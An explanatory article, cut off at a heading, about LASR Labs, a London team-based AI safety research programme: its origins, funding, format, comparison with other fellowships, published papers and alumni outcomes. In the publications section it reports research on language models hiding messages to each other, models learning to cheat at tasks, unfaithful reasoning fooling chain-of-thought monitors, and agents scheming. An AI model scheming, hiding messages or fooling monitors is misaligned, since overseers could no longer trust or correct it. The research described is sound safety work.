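# LASR Labs: London's team-based AI safety research programme

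## What is LASR Labs, and how did it begin?

London AI Safety Research (LASR) Labs is a research programme for people who want to start a career in technical AI safety, the field that studies how to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Arcadia Impact, a London charity, currently runs the programme about twice a year. Participants receive a stipend and work full-time in London for 13 weeks, in teams of three or four. Each team has to write and submit a research paper, supervised by an experienced researcher who usually also has a job elsewhere. LASR Labs looks for applicants who hope to join a technical safety team within the next year. Past participants include undergraduates, engineers with ten years at Google, and people with doctorates in chemistry or physics who had never worked directly on AI safety.

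The programme both trains new researchers and produces research. Its founders mainly wanted to let newcomers try the work, but LASR Labs now emphasises the research and calls the programme "built for research output". Most of the public evidence on both the training and the research comes from the organisers and their funders.

### The organisations around the programme

Arcadia Impact started out as London EA Hub, or LEAH. EA stands for effective altruism, a movement whose members try to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good. Around the start of 2024, Arcadia Impact announced its present name and described three lines of work: support for effective altruism groups at four London universities, a project called Safe AI London for people seeking careers in AI safety, and a shared office in central London. It registered as a charity on 27 February 2025, according to *ARCADIA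 IMPACT*, its entry on the Charity Commission's register. Its legal objects include educating the public about catastrophic risks, particularly those from AI. Arcadia Impact now lists LASR Labs first among its projects, ahead of several programmes in AI governance and engineering. In July 2026, one group left the charity to found Generality Labs, which works on evaluating AI systems, with $4.4 million from the grant-maker Coefficient Giving.

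The teams work in the office of the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA). Good Ventures' *London Initiative for Safe AI — General Support (2025)*, a grant notice from March 2025, describes LISA as a registered charity and research centre that supports London's AI safety community. Its office also houses groups such as Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. When Arcadia Impact announced its new name, a reader asked how it related to LISA. The reply was that the two had no official connection and had not worked together, and that LISA served people already doing research while Arcadia's events were for students and young professionals new to the subject. LASR Labs has since linked the two organisations.

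The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until 2025, is the government body that tests and studies advanced AI. It does not run LASR Labs, but people move between the two. Three of the nine supervisors LASR Labs names from its current and previous rounds work at UK AISI, and the organisers list it first among the places where former participants have found jobs.

In November 2024 the UK government launched the Laboratory for AI Security Research, which is also known as LASR but is separate from LASR Labs. The laboratory's *LASR Validate* (2024) describes its first programme, which supported six small and medium-sized companies working on such things as secure containers for software in hostile environments and defences against poisoned inputs. LASR Labs used the abbreviation first, and was already recruiting under that name in April 2024. The two are easy to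 confuse because both have run programmes in London and "AI safety" and "AI security" are close in meaning.

### From Oxford internships to AI Safety Hub

In June 2022 the Long-Term Future Fund, which pays for work on risks to humanity's long-term future, awarded Julia Karbing $60,000. The grant was for paid internships for "promising Oxford students to try out supervised AI Safety research projects", according to *April 2023*, the fund's report on its grants since January 2022 (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). The report does not include the number of students who took part or what came of the projects.

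Other groups were building similar programmes. In the same month, the fund awarded $316,000 to SERI MATS, which pairs newcomers with established researchers in alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend), and $180,200 to the PIBBSS fellowship. Caleb Parikh, one of the fund's managers, recalled in the report that junior researchers had very few chances to try alignment research when MATS began. Karbing's grant was small compared with these and was for students at one university.

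Karbing also directed AI Safety Hub, a new organisation that aimed to build the AI safety field. Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025, recommended two grants to the hub, totalling $203,959, for start-up costs and contractors. A further grant of £37,359 went to what Open Philanthropy called the hub's "Safety Labs" program, which would match students doing AI safety research with mentors. That grant followed support in September 2022, presumably the first two grants.

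The Oxford internships and AI Safety Hub Labs, as the programme was then called, were therefore linked by Karbing and by their format, a supervised project for people at the start of their careers. A list LASR Labs published in 2024 also suggests that the 2023 round was not the first. Its topics from "previous rounds" included concept extrapolation, the problem of how an AI system should extend an idea it has learned to situations unlike its training examples, but none of the five projects of 2023 was about that. The topic may well have come from the Oxford students of 2022, though the organisers have not said so explicitly.

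### The 2023 round

AI Safety Hub Labs ran for 12 weeks in the summer of 2023. Participants worked part-time or full-time in groups of three to five, each group under a more senior safety researcher, and AI Safety Hub managed the projects. Every group aimed to produce a preprint, a paper posted online before or without peer review, in the style of a machine learning conference or workshop paper. A main conference paper has passed full review at a meeting such as NeurIPS, ICLR or ICML, the field's leading conferences. Workshops are smaller meetings held alongside these conferences, and their review is usually lighter.

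The 22 participants worked in five teams, two with five members and three with four. Their research topics ranged from deception by language models to collusion between AI agents.

None of them were paid. AI Safety Hub attributed this to "funding constraints" without elaborating, but the timing fits what Bergal and colleagues reported about the Long-Term Future Fund. The fund had raised its bar for grants at the end of 2022 because it had less money available, and by its own estimate the new bar would have ruled out 28% of its earlier grants from that year. If the £37,359 from Open Philanthropy paid for the 2023 round, as its description suggests, it came to about £1,700 per participant, far too little to live on for 12 weeks. The round was therefore open mainly to people who had savings, another income or a university place. LASR Labs cites the 2023 results in support of its current programme,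 which differs in being paid and full-time.

The organisers had originally set out to enable people to start working on AI safety research, and they felt they had succeeded. They also said they were "pleasantly surprised by the quality of research" after just 12 weeks. At that point, workshops had accepted papers from three of the teams, and the other two had papers under review.

The surprise is believable, since AI Safety Hub's aim was to train people and it had no need to promise good papers. It also published the limitations of four of the five projects alongside their results. But the organisers were judging their own programme, and in the same post they were looking for supervisors and organisers for 2024. Acceptances by outside reviewers are better evidence, and by the spring of 2024 four of the five teams had one from a NeurIPS workshop or ICLR.

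### A new name and a new host

The new name appeared in spring 2024, in a call for applications due by 24 April. The call described LASR Labs as "previously run as AI Safety Hub Labs" and was published under the name of Erin Robertson, who was also the contact for applicants. In its autumn call for the next round, LASR Labs quoted a participant from that summer who thanked "Erin and Charlie" for finding excellent supervisors with well-defined projects. LASR Labs did not mention Karbing in either call or explain why the name and the people had changed, though AI Safety Hub's earlier search for organisers suggests that its own staff did not expect to run the next round alone.

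The format changed along with the name. Participants could no longer work part-time, the teams moved into the LISA office, and the planned team size became four. For that first summer, LASR Labs offered travel expenses and weekday meals but mentioned no stipend. For the next round, in spring 2025, it offered a stipend of £11,000 and added a thirteenth week. The stipend for winter 2027 is £15,000.

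The move to Arcadia Impact is harder to date. In November 2023 Open Philanthropy (2023) recommended £318,410 to Arcadia for student groups at four London universities and a coworking space, but did not mention a research programme. Arcadia described no such programme when it announced its new name soon afterwards. By October 2024 Arcadia had a research programme. Good Ventures' *Arcadia Impact — EA and AI Group Support in London* (2024) lists the London AI Safety Research Labs among the projects that a £1,256,600 grant to the charity would support. The programme therefore joined Arcadia, at least for funding, between January and October 2024.

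Open Philanthropy recommended a third grant, of £230,010, to LASR Labs under its own name, probably between those two. The exact date is uncertain, but 2024 is the likeliest year, because the grant uses the programme's new name and a separate grant would have made less sense once Arcadia was receiving money on the programme's behalf. Open Philanthropy treated LASR Labs mainly as a way of bringing people into the field. It described the programme as one that helps people move into full-time AI safety careers, and it filed the grant under building a community of people who work on global catastrophic risks, whereas its grants to AI Safety Hub had come under risks from advanced AI.

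The October 2024 grant is the latest known to name the programme. It also paid for Arcadia's office, its student groups and Safe AI London, and LASR Labs' share is not public.

Nearly all of this money comes from Open Philanthropy, which funded AI Safety Hub, LASR Labs and Arcadia Impact in turn, and recommended £1,268,000 for LISA in March 2025. It also indirectly funded part of the first Oxford grant, because it supplied about 45% of the Long-Term Future Fund's money in 2022. Open Philanthropy has presumably seen something it likes, since it keeps returning with larger grants, and it may have seen figures that aren't public. But its notices give the purpose of each grant and no results, so they can't replace an outside evaluation.

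### The rounds so far

LASR Labs calls the participants in a round a cohort. Six rounds have finished since summer 2023, and a seventh begins in January 2027.

| Round | Dates | Length | Participants and teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 (AI Safety Hub Labs) | Summer 2023 | 12 weeks | 22 people in five teams |
| Summer 2024 | 1 July to 20 September 2024 | 12 weeks | Teams of four planned; total unknown |
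| Spring 2025 | 10 February to 9 May 2025 | 13 weeks | Teams of three or four; total unknown |
| Summer 2025 | 28 July to 24 October 2025 | 13 weeks | Teams of three or four; total unknown |
| Winter 2026 | January to April 2026 | 13 weeks | Teams of three or four; six supervisors |
| Summer 2026 | 20 July to 16 October 2026 | 13 weeks | Teams of three or four; total unknown |
| Winter 2027 | 11 January to 9 April 2027 | 13 weeks | Not yet begun |

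2023 is the only year for which the organisers named every participant. LASR Labs named six supervisors for winter 2026, which would mean 18 to 24 participants if each led one team. The summer 2024 programme produced five papers, but a team can write more than one, so the number of teams is unclear. LASR Labs reports several of its results as percentages of a cohort or of all former participants, and without the totals a reader cannot work out how many people those percentages represent.

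### A change in the stated aim

In its first call of 2024, LASR Labs promised participants a paper and a blog post "contributing to AI safety". By the autumn it had a more specific aim, to reduce the risk of "loss of control to advanced AI", meaning that people can no longer direct, correct or switch off the AI systems they have built. It stated its aim in the same words for the summer 2025 round.

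In a call that appears to be for the winter 2026 round, LASR Labs changed the description of its focus to "reducing the risk of existential risk from advanced AI", and it repeated the phrase for summer 2026 and winter 2027. An existential risk is one that threatens human extinction or the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. The organisers gave no reason for the change in any of these calls. The repeated "risk" looks like the result of a quick edit in which somebody put a new term into the old sentence.

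The old wording, with loss of control as the concern, also stayed in use. It was still on the LASR Labs website after applications for winter 2026 had closed, and it appeared in an August 2026 notice on a listings site, *London AI Safety Research (LASR) Labs Winter 2027 (£15,000 stipend)* (Ogar, 2026).

As worded, the new aim is broader than the old one in an important respect, because it includes catastrophes that people could cause by misusing AI, such as an engineered pandemic, even if nobody loses control of the AI system. The choice of projects shows little sign of this change. The topics LASR Labs listed for winter 2026 include model organisms, which are AI models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so that they can study the fault, and evaluation awareness, which is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. Both mainly concern whether people can keep control of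 AI systems. Since autumn 2024, LASR Labs has also kept the sentence that follows the aim, which commits it to "concrete threat models", meaning specific accounts of how an AI system could cause serious harm.

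## How does a team get from a question to a paper in 13 weeks?

Applications for the winter 2027 round closed on 20 September 2026, and LASR Labs planned to send offers in November, after a skills assessment and an interview. It had not yet announced the supervisors when it invited applications, so people applied without knowing who would supervise them or what they would work on. Participants will choose between projects only after the programme starts.

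### Getting in

LASR Labs looks for technical ability, research ability and communication skills. Technical ability means experience of machine learning engineering and strong quantitative skills. Research ability includes a willingness to experiment and to keep working while much is uncertain. Applicants should also be able to develop a theory of change, which explains how a project's results would reduce the risk from AI. Communication skills include explaining what an experiment showed and being open about one's reasoning.

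LASR Labs now asks applicants for more technical experience than it used to. In spring 2024 it asked for "at least some machine learning experience". For the summer 2025 round it asked for experience of machine learning engineering and mentioned a theory of change for the first time. There are still no formal requirements, but LASR Labs expects successful applicants to have done some relevant research, worked with language models, worked in industry or started a doctorate in a field such as computer science or physics. In *Apply to LASR Labs by March 30th!*, a March 2026 email to a mailing list for women in machine learning, Nawab (2026) described the programme as one for people "ready to move from learning about AI safety to actively contributing". Past participants include undergraduates and chemists, so people can get in without the usual background, but LASR Labs gives no breakdown that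 would show how common this is.

There are no public figures for how many people apply to LASR Labs or how many it accepts, but similar fellowships are hard to get into. The larger MATS programme had 2,203 applicants for summer 2026 and made 126 offers, or 5.7%, according to MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*. It accepted 33% in summer 2022. The Pivotal Research Fellowship, which shares the LISA office with LASR Labs, typically accepts about 3%, according to Häberli, Tilman and colleagues (2026) in *Pivotal Research Fellowship applications are open (deadline May 3)*. LASR Labs recruits from much the same pool, so its rate is probably also below 10%, but that is a guess.

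### Week 0

In week 0, the first of the 13 weeks, participants study a handful of proposed research projects and assess them critically, with help from LASR staff. At the end of the week they say which projects they prefer, and the staff match them into teams.

The assessment is partly about whether a project would matter if it succeeded. LASR Labs wants participants to learn about different research agendas and their "routes to value", the steps by which a result would make AI safer. For example, models might behave better when they recognise a test, which would make them look safer than they are. A project on evaluation awareness could find a way to detect this recognition, so that testers could correct for it. A participant could then ask whether each step is plausible, whether someone else is already doing the work, and whether four people could get a result in 12 weeks.

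The organisers spend a week on this because they believe two projects carried out equally well "can differ enormously in how much they matter". They therefore consider choosing the question "itself a research decision", and often the one with the most leverage. They added this argument for winter 2027. For summer 2026, LASR Labs said only that judging projects is an essential skill that often takes many years to develop.

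In 2024 LASR Labs called this skill "research taste", an understanding of which projects might be promising. It now adds that hiring managers at AI safety organisations count research taste among the most important skills they look for. Research taste takes years to learn, so a week cannot teach it, and LASR Labs promises only "space to develop" it. The exercise is also narrower than a senior researcher's work, because participants judge proposals that other people have prepared and don't have to come up with a new question themselves.

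Participants have more influence over the research when they have more proposals to choose from. In 2024 LASR Labs planned to present about 12, and the round produced five papers, so participants probably turned down more than half of the proposals. Since then it has presented "a handful". If that means about as many proposals as teams, nearly every project goes ahead regardless of what participants think of it, and week 0 is mainly for deciding who works on which. LASR Labs has not said how many proposals go unused.

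LASR Labs also has not said recently how many people get a project they wanted. In 2023 every participant joined one of their top-rated projects, but it is unclear how many projects each person could rate that highly.

### Twelve weeks of research

Teams have the remaining 12 weeks to do the research, write the paper and submit it. A conference paper, workshop paper or preprint meets the requirement, so a team can complete the programme even if every conference rejects its paper.

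The team does the research and writing with guidance from a supervisor. The projects also seem to come from the supervisors, whom LASR Labs recruits before each round. Supervisors have tended to come from Google DeepMind, UK AISI, Apollo Research and leading British universities. LASR Labs does not say how many hours they spend with their teams. One participant from summer 2024 told LASR Labs that their supervisor was "very hands-on", but other supervisors may work differently.

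LASR staff manage the projects. They also run workshops on writing, engineering and research, bring in speakers, coach participants on their careers and help them stay productive. In 2024 all of this support was optional "except accountability". LASR Labs has not explained what accountability involves, but it presumably means regular checks that a team is on track to finish.

The training has changed as the entry requirements have risen. In 2024 LASR Labs offered pair programming, reading groups and sessions to improve participants' machine learning skills. By summer 2025 it had replaced these with the workshops. By summer 2026 it had added "cutting-edge guidance on automating research workflows". This probably means using AI systems to write code, run experiments and search the literature, but LASR Labs gives no details. For winter 2027 it offers the same guidance and names automated research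 skills as a reason to choose the programme over others.

The stipend for winter 2027 is £15,000, or about £1,150 a week. It was £11,000, or about £850 a week, from spring 2025 to summer 2026. Participants also get food, office space and flights, but find and pay for their own housing. Those without the right to work in the UK get help with a visa under the Government Authorised Exchange programme. In 2024 they had to arrange their own visas, with little more than letters of recommendation from the organisers.

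### How other fellowships do it

LASR Labs lists MATS, Pivotal and ERA among similar programmes applicants might consider. All three pay their fellows and find them a mentor, but they are organised around individual researchers.

MATS (2026) told applicants for its summer round that most fellows work on an independent project, which they usually define with their mentor in the early weeks. Some team up. Of the ten projects MATS (2025) chose for talks at its summer 2025 symposium, six listed one person, three listed two and one listed three. For winter 2027, MATS offers $6,400 a month, free housing and up to $16,000 a month for computing on technical projects. LASR Labs lists neither housing nor a computing budget among its terms.

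Pivotal does nearly the opposite of LASR Labs' week 0. It used to select fellows first and find them mentors later, but *Applications open* (2025) announced a "mentor-first" model, in which people apply to work with particular mentors so that projects are well defined from the start. LASR Labs also wants well-defined projects, but it leaves the choice until participants have compared several. Pivotal's model suits people who already know what they want to study, but anyone still deciding is better off with week 0.

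ERA, a fellowship in Cambridge, also settles projects after admission, but it lets fellows develop their own ideas. It then finds each fellow a mentor, according to ERA's *About the Fellowship*. Fellows must produce something in writing, but ERA's *Frequently Asked Questions* allows anything from a policy brief to code. ERA tries to arrange group projects for fellows who ask for one.

| Fellowship | Length and place | Who does a project | When the project is settled | Expected output | Funded extension |
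|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LASR Labs, winter 2027 | 13 weeks, London | Team of three or four | In week 0, from a shortlist | Submitted paper | None listed |
| MATS, winter 2027 | 12 weeks, Berkeley or London | Mostly one person | Mentor before admission, project in the early weeks | Research plan and poster in past rounds | 6 to 12 months |
| Pivotal, summer 2026 | 9 weeks, London | One person with a mentor | Mentor before admission | Typically a paper or policy brief | Up to 6 months |
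| ERA, winter 2027 | 10 weeks, Cambridge | Usually one person | After admission | Written work in any suitable format, and a presentation | 6 months or more for top fellows |

LASR Labs therefore differs from the others most clearly in its teams and its compulsory paper. A LASR team is also supposed to have finished by the end of the programme, whereas many fellows at MATS and Pivotal continue after the main programme ends. About three quarters of MATS fellows stay on after the first 12 weeks, and Pivotal gave extensions to about 90% of those who sought one in its last cohort.

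### Are teams and a fixed deadline a good idea?

LASR Labs argues that a full-time team of three or four can make research more rigorous, and that its members hold one another to account. A participant from summer 2024 said that working in a team also made progress faster.

A LASR team of four working for 12 weeks puts in 48 weeks of labour, and a team of three puts in 36. A MATS fellow who stays for the extension puts in roughly 38 to 64 weeks alone. The two kinds of project may get a similar amount of work, but the LASR team does it in three months. Its members can run several experiments at once and check one another's code. A team can't do much to speed up research in which each experiment depends on the result of the last, and people who have only just met will lose some time to coordination.

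Working in teams also lets each supervisor guide more people, although LASR Labs doesn't give this as a reason for using teams. Each LASR supervisor guides three or four people, while in summer 2025 MATS had 57 mentors for 98 fellows. A team member presumably gets less of the supervisor's attention, but can take many everyday questions to teammates.

Automation could weaken the case for teams. If AI systems write the code and run the experiments, one person can do more of the work that used to take four people. Choosing a good question would matter more, which fits the new emphasis on week 0. LASR Labs hasn't made this connection, and it still presents teamwork and automation together as attractions of the programme.

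The objections to team projects are also inferences, since LASR Labs doesn't discuss them in its calls. One concerns credit. LASR Labs tells applicants that they will leave with a published result and evidence that they can do research. But a paper by four newcomers and a supervisor is weaker evidence about any one of them than a paper by a single newcomer, because an employer can't see who had the ideas and who ran the experiments. The supervisor could explain this in a reference. The team may also have written a better paper than any member could have written alone, in which case each member shares the credit for more valuable work.

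Participants also have less choice of topic than they would on their own, because three or four people must agree on one project from the shortlist. LASR Labs recommends the programme to people who are "open to learning in-depth about many different kinds of projects". Somebody with a firm research idea would probably do better at ERA, or at MATS with a sympathetic mentor.

The deadline is a more serious problem, because it can affect which questions the programme takes on. A supervisor who needs a paper from newcomers within 12 weeks has good reason to propose something safe, such as testing a known method on a new model. Participants have the same incentive when they state their preferences, since they want a paper to show employers. Week 0 is meant to counter this by making people ask how much a project matters, and LASR Labs requires every project to address a concrete threat model. But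 a project can meet that requirement and still be a small, predictable step, and the most important question on the list may be impossible to answer by April.

One advantage of the deadline is that it makes people finish. Newcomers can easily spend three months reading and refining a plan, and LASR Labs contrasts its own approach with programmes built around "open-ended exploration". Because a preprint is enough, a team can also take a risk and write up a negative result if the idea fails. It's hard to tell from outside whether teams feel free to do so. Comparing the projects they chose with those they turned down in week 0 would help, but there doesn't seem to be a public list of the rejected ones.

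## What have the teams published, and how good is it?

The first three cohorts, from summer 2023 to spring 2025, wrote about 14 papers. The organisers' figures imply that at least four were accepted at main conferences and most of the others at workshops. The three cohorts since then have published very little so far.

### The record by cohort

The five teams of 2023 each wrote one paper. AI Safety Hub reported that three were accepted. These covered collusion between AI agents, a method for telling from a language model's internal activity whether a sentence is true, and the effects of reinforcement learning (training by reward) on what a language model relies on. The other two covered deception by language models and ways of specifying a task. ICLR probably accepted one of those two, which would bring the total to the four acceptances that LASR Labs later counted.

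The 2024 cohort wrote five papers, and NeurIPS workshops accepted all of them. One is about language models that hide messages to each other in ordinary text, another is about honest models that learn to cheat at their tasks, and the other three study the internal workings of language models. Stefan Heimersheim, then at Apollo Research, supervised both *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* and *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*. One team probably wrote both, in which case the cohort had four teams and about 16 people.

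LASR Labs says that NeurIPS accepted half of the spring 2025 cohort's papers, but doesn't say how many that was. In its call for winter 2027, it reported three main conference papers at NeurIPS 2025, including one oral presentation. NeurIPS's listing for the 4 December 2025 session *Oral 4A Language Model 2* includes *A is for Absorption* (2024), by Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, which a team from the 2024 cohort wrote. The summer 2025 cohort started in late July, after the May submission deadline, so the other two papers most likely came from spring 2025. If those two were half of the spring cohort's papers, it wrote four. LASR Labs mentioned the oral in the same sentence as the 50% figure, so a reader could easily credit it to the spring 2025 cohort by mistake.

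McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues wrote one of the other two, *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, about a way to notice, using little computing power, when a conversation with a language model could lead to serious harm. This paper probably also won the best paper award that LASR Labs reports from an ICML 2025 workshop. LASR Labs does not name the winner, but McKenzie gave the first contributed talk at the workshop on actionable interpretability that July. The third may be the paper that Arnav, Bernabeu Perez and colleagues (2025) summarised in *Unfaithful Reasoning Can Fool Chain-of-Thought Monitoring*, on how far people can rely on a model's written reasoning to catch bad behaviour. The summary went online in June 2025, which fits the dates.

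One paper is known from the summer 2025 cohort, a study of when language-model agents scheme. No paper can be firmly tied to either 2026 cohort. In August, MINT Research's *Alignment and Control* (2026) covered a post by Fornasiere and colleagues on a blind spot in AI tools that read other models' internal activity. The post extends work done at LASR Labs, but it is unclear which cohort did that work. The winter 2026 teams finished in April and the summer 2026 teams in October, so some of their papers may still be under review.

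| Cohort | Papers | Workshops | Main conferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | 5 | 3 at NeurIPS 2023 | Probably 1, at ICLR |
| Summer 2024 | 5 | 5 at NeurIPS 2024 | At least 1, the NeurIPS 2025 oral |
| Spring 2025 | Probably 4 | At least 1, at ICML 2025 | Probably 2, at NeurIPS 2025 |
| Summer 2025 | At least 1 | None known | None known |
| Winter and summer 2026 | None identified | None known | None known |

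A paper can appear in both of the last two columns. The organisers don't always distinguish between the two kinds of acceptance. In the winter 2027 call, they wrote that recent cohorts had published at "NeurIPS, ICLR, and ICML workshops", which could mean workshops at all three conferences or only at ICML.

### Feature absorption

*A is for Absorption* is about a tool for finding out what a language model represents as it processes text. The model turns each token, a word or piece of a word, into a long list of numbers called activations. It can represent far more concepts than the list has numbers, so a single number usually helps represent many unrelated concepts and means little by itself.

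A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that researchers train to pull the concepts apart. Its encoder converts the activations into a much longer list of units, most of which are zero for any given token. Its decoder then adds up the directions that belong to the active units to rebuild the original activations. A common training objective is to minimise

loss = ‖a − â‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

where a is the original activations, â is the rebuilt version, fᵢ is how strongly unit i fires, and λ sets how heavily the sum of all this firing counts against the SAE. The penalty on firing is there to make the SAE explain each token with a few units, in the hope that each unit will stand for one concept that a person can recognise.

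Chanin and colleagues showed that the penalty can have the opposite effect when one concept never occurs without another. For example, let A be "starts with S" and B be "is the word *short*", so A is present whenever B is. Suppose the two concepts are perpendicular directions of length 1, and each unit's direction must also have length 1. An SAE could give each concept its own unit, or it could keep a unit for A and point the other unit halfway between A and B, so that unit represents both.

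| Token | One unit per concept | One unit for A, one for A and B together |
|---|---|---|
| Starts with S, but isn't *short* | A fires at 1: cost 1 | A fires at 1: cost 1 |
| *short* | A and B both fire at 1: cost 2 | Only the combined unit fires, at √2: cost 1.41 |

Both arrangements rebuild the activations perfectly, but the combined unit lowers the sparsity penalty on *short*. If A is present in 25% of tokens and B in 5%, the average penalty falls from 0.30 to 0.27. Training therefore favours an SAE in which the "starts with S" unit does not activate on *short*, even though the word starts with S. Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption, because the unit for the specific concept has absorbed the general one.

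They tested the explanation on artificial data with four concepts, which occurred at the rates in this example. An SAE with four units recovered all four concepts when they occurred independently. When one concept could occur only alongside another, absorption appeared only in the units for those two. The final paper also includes a proof that absorption lowers the loss in this situation.

Few real concepts always go together, so the team also let B occur without A 5% of the time. The unit for A then still fired when both were present, though more weakly than it should have. With a penalty four times as large, it stopped firing in those cases. Absorption therefore doesn't require an exact hierarchy, but it does depend on the strength of the penalty.

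### The first-letter test

To look for absorption in a real model, the team needed a concept whose right answer is always clear, so they chose the first letter of a word. They showed Gemma 2 2B, Google's small language model, a few examples, such as "tartan" starting with T and "mirth" with M, followed by a new word whose first letter it had to supply. They then examined the activations at the new word.

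For each letter, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that uses all the activations at once, as a benchmark for how much information about the letter was available. They compared each probe with the SAE unit that matched it most closely. The SAEs came from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection, and each had about 16,000 or 65,000 units.

No SAE did as well as the probe. In the sparsest SAEs, the units for letters seldom fired on the wrong words but missed many of the right ones, while in the least sparse they missed few of the right words but often fired on wrong ones. One SAE had a unit for S with an F1 score of 0.81, where 1 means no missed words and no false alarms. It fired on most words starting with S but not on "short", where a unit for that specific word fired instead.

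The team checked whether this other unit was supplying the first letter. It was about a fifth as closely aligned with the probe's "starts with S" direction as the main unit, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount. Switching it off affected the model's preference for the right letter far more than switching off any other unit. After the team removed the part of the unit that pointed towards "starts with S", switching it off no longer had a significant effect.

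They then turned this check into a measurement, the absorption rate, which is the number of words with a clear case of absorption divided by the number the probe classifies correctly. A case counts only if every unit for the letter is inactive and a single other unit, partly aligned with the probe, has a much larger effect on the answer than the rest. The team found absorption in all of the hundreds of SAEs they tested, including some they had trained themselves on small Llama and Qwen models. Wider and sparser SAEs had higher rates, and no choice of size or sparsity removed the problem.

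The rates are less solid than the finding that absorption exists. The team set the thresholds for a "clear case" by looking at the data. The rates are probably too low, because the definition excludes cases where several units share the absorbed concept or where the main unit fires weakly. The measurement also fails after layer 17 of the Gemma model, because by then the model has moved the information about the letter to a later position in the text.

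A more important limitation is that all the evidence from real models concerns spelling. The artificial data give a good reason to expect absorption elsewhere, since hierarchies are common (every dog is an animal, for example). Chanin and colleagues were particularly concerned about units that seem to track bias or deception, but they didn't test whether absorption affects them. If it does, a deception unit could look reliable on the examples people check and still miss some kinds of deception entirely.

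### From a 12-week project to an oral

The 2024 round ended on 20 September, and the team posted a preprint of *A is for Absorption* the same month. A NeurIPS workshop accepted the paper later that year. In the abstract of the workshop version, whose title ended with "in Spelling Tasks", the team presented first letters as a case study and wrote that absorption "may present an obstacle" to using SAEs in practice.

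At that stage the team suspected that concepts occurring together caused absorption, but hadn't shown it. They ran the experiments on artificial data after the programme. The final version included those experiments and the proof. Its title no longer mentioned spelling, and it had a sixth author, Satvik Golechha, listed as independent. The team presented it at NeurIPS more than 14 months after the round ended.

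In 12 weeks, newcomers with a good supervisor found a real fault in a widely used tool. They needed longer to find the explanation that made the result matter beyond spelling. Such follow-up work depends on whether participants continue in their own time after the round. The 2026 cohorts' papers could still improve a good deal if they do.

The team has made some progress towards a fix. Absorption needs the encoder and decoder to differ, because the unit for A must not respond to *short* but must still point in the direction of A. When the team forced the encoder and decoder to share the same weights, absorption disappeared from the artificial data. In a harder version with more concepts than dimensions, the SAE still learned the right concepts but no longer rebuilt the data perfectly. The team had not tried the method on a real language model, and in the final paper they still described finding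 a solution as the main goal for future work.

Heimersheim's team found a different problem with SAEs in the same summer. They could not imitate GPT-2's real activations by switching on an arbitrary collection of SAE units, but they got much closer when they accounted for how the units relate to one another. A list of active units therefore leaves out some of the structure that the model uses.

### Two other kinds of project

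The 2023 comparison of ways to specify a task was mostly mathematics and involved no language models. Reinforcement learning designers usually specify a task with a Markov reward, a number for each step that depends only on the current situation and action. Some tasks don't fit this form. If a robot has to visit a room once and then stay away, a reward based only on its position would be the same for the first visit and the second. Linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens over time, can express the rule directly.

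Subramani, Williams, Heitmann and Holm, supervised by Joar Skalse, compared 17 such formalisms, including three ways of giving an agent several objectives at once. For each pair, they worked out whether one could express every task the other could, and used the answers to arrange all 17 by expressive power. They also collected examples of tasks that particular formalisms can't express. These limits matter for safety because most methods for learning what people want assume that a Markov reward can capture it. If it can't, a system could learn its reward perfectly and still pursue the wrong goal.

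AI Safety Hub acknowledged three limits to the comparison. The team considered only whether a formalism can express a task exactly, although a close approximation might be good enough in practice. Some of the more expressive formalisms might need changes before anyone could use them to train a system, and those changes could alter the ranking. The results also apply mainly to agents with a fixed policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions that doesn't change over time. Within these limits, a correct proof will still hold when new models appear.

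The summer 2025 study of scheming is much more exposed to that problem. An agent schemes when it secretly pursues goals that its developers or users did not intend. David Lindner's team divided the possible causes into features of the agent (its underlying model, standing instructions and tools) and features of its situation (the stakes, how closely people oversee it, and how far its actions can affect the outcome). The team varied these factors systematically in four realistic settings.

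This design can show more than a single demonstration of scheming could, because researchers can use it to test which conditions make scheming more or less common. But four settings cover few of the situations in which people use agents, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently outside it. The results also come from 2025 models, and the division into factors may well stay useful for longer than the measured rates.

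### What acceptance shows

Workshop reviewers accepted all five papers from 2024. This suggests that the teams can reliably produce competent work on subjects other researchers care about, but it doesn't show which of the papers are better.

Main conferences are more selective. NeurIPS accepts roughly a quarter of submissions, so two out of four for spring 2025 is a good result, though the sample is small. If each of the four papers had a 25% chance, two or more would get in about 26% of the time. The result is more impressive because most authors were new to the field, but experienced supervisors helped choose the questions.

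The apparent rise from workshops in 2024 to main conferences in 2025 may be partly due to timing. The 2024 round finished four months after that year's NeurIPS deadline, when workshops were the only way into the conference. The spring 2025 round finished on 9 May, a few days before the 2025 deadline. Over all three cohorts, about four of the 14 papers reached a main conference, and the teams may not have submitted some of the others to one.

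The NeurIPS oral is the best single piece of evidence, since the conference gives oral slots to only a tiny share of submissions. It shows how good a LASR project can be, but it is much weaker evidence about a typical project, because any programme that produces enough papers will have an outstanding one.

These reviewers looked for work that was new, sound and interesting to other researchers. They didn't have to decide whether it made AI safer. *A is for Absorption* would reduce risk if, for example, a developer who was about to rely on an SAE unit to detect deception chose a better method because of the paper. Nobody has reported such a case. A study that no conference has accepted could do more good if a government tester found it useful.

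Later use by other researchers is a more direct sign of value, and there is a little of it. *SchemeArena* (2026), another stress test of scheming in language-model agents, cites the summer 2025 study. This shows that people working on the same problem have noticed the study, but not that they relied on it. Fornasiere and colleagues extended work from LASR Labs, but they may have been continuing their own project. In its calls for applicants, LASR Labs reports acceptances, prizes and jobs, but it has not yet identified an AI developer or public body that changed what it does because of one of the papers.

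## Where do participants go afterwards, and how much is due to the programme?

In both of its 2026 calls for applicants, LASR Labs reported that 90% of its alumni had gone on to work in AI safety or security. In the later call, for winter 2027, it named six of their employers: two public bodies (UK AISI and the EU AI Act office), Apollo Research, Coefficient Giving, the safety research group Geodesic Research, and the OpenAI team that tests models for dangerous capabilities. LASR Labs has not published the details that readers would need to interpret the 90% figure.

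### What the 90% figure covers

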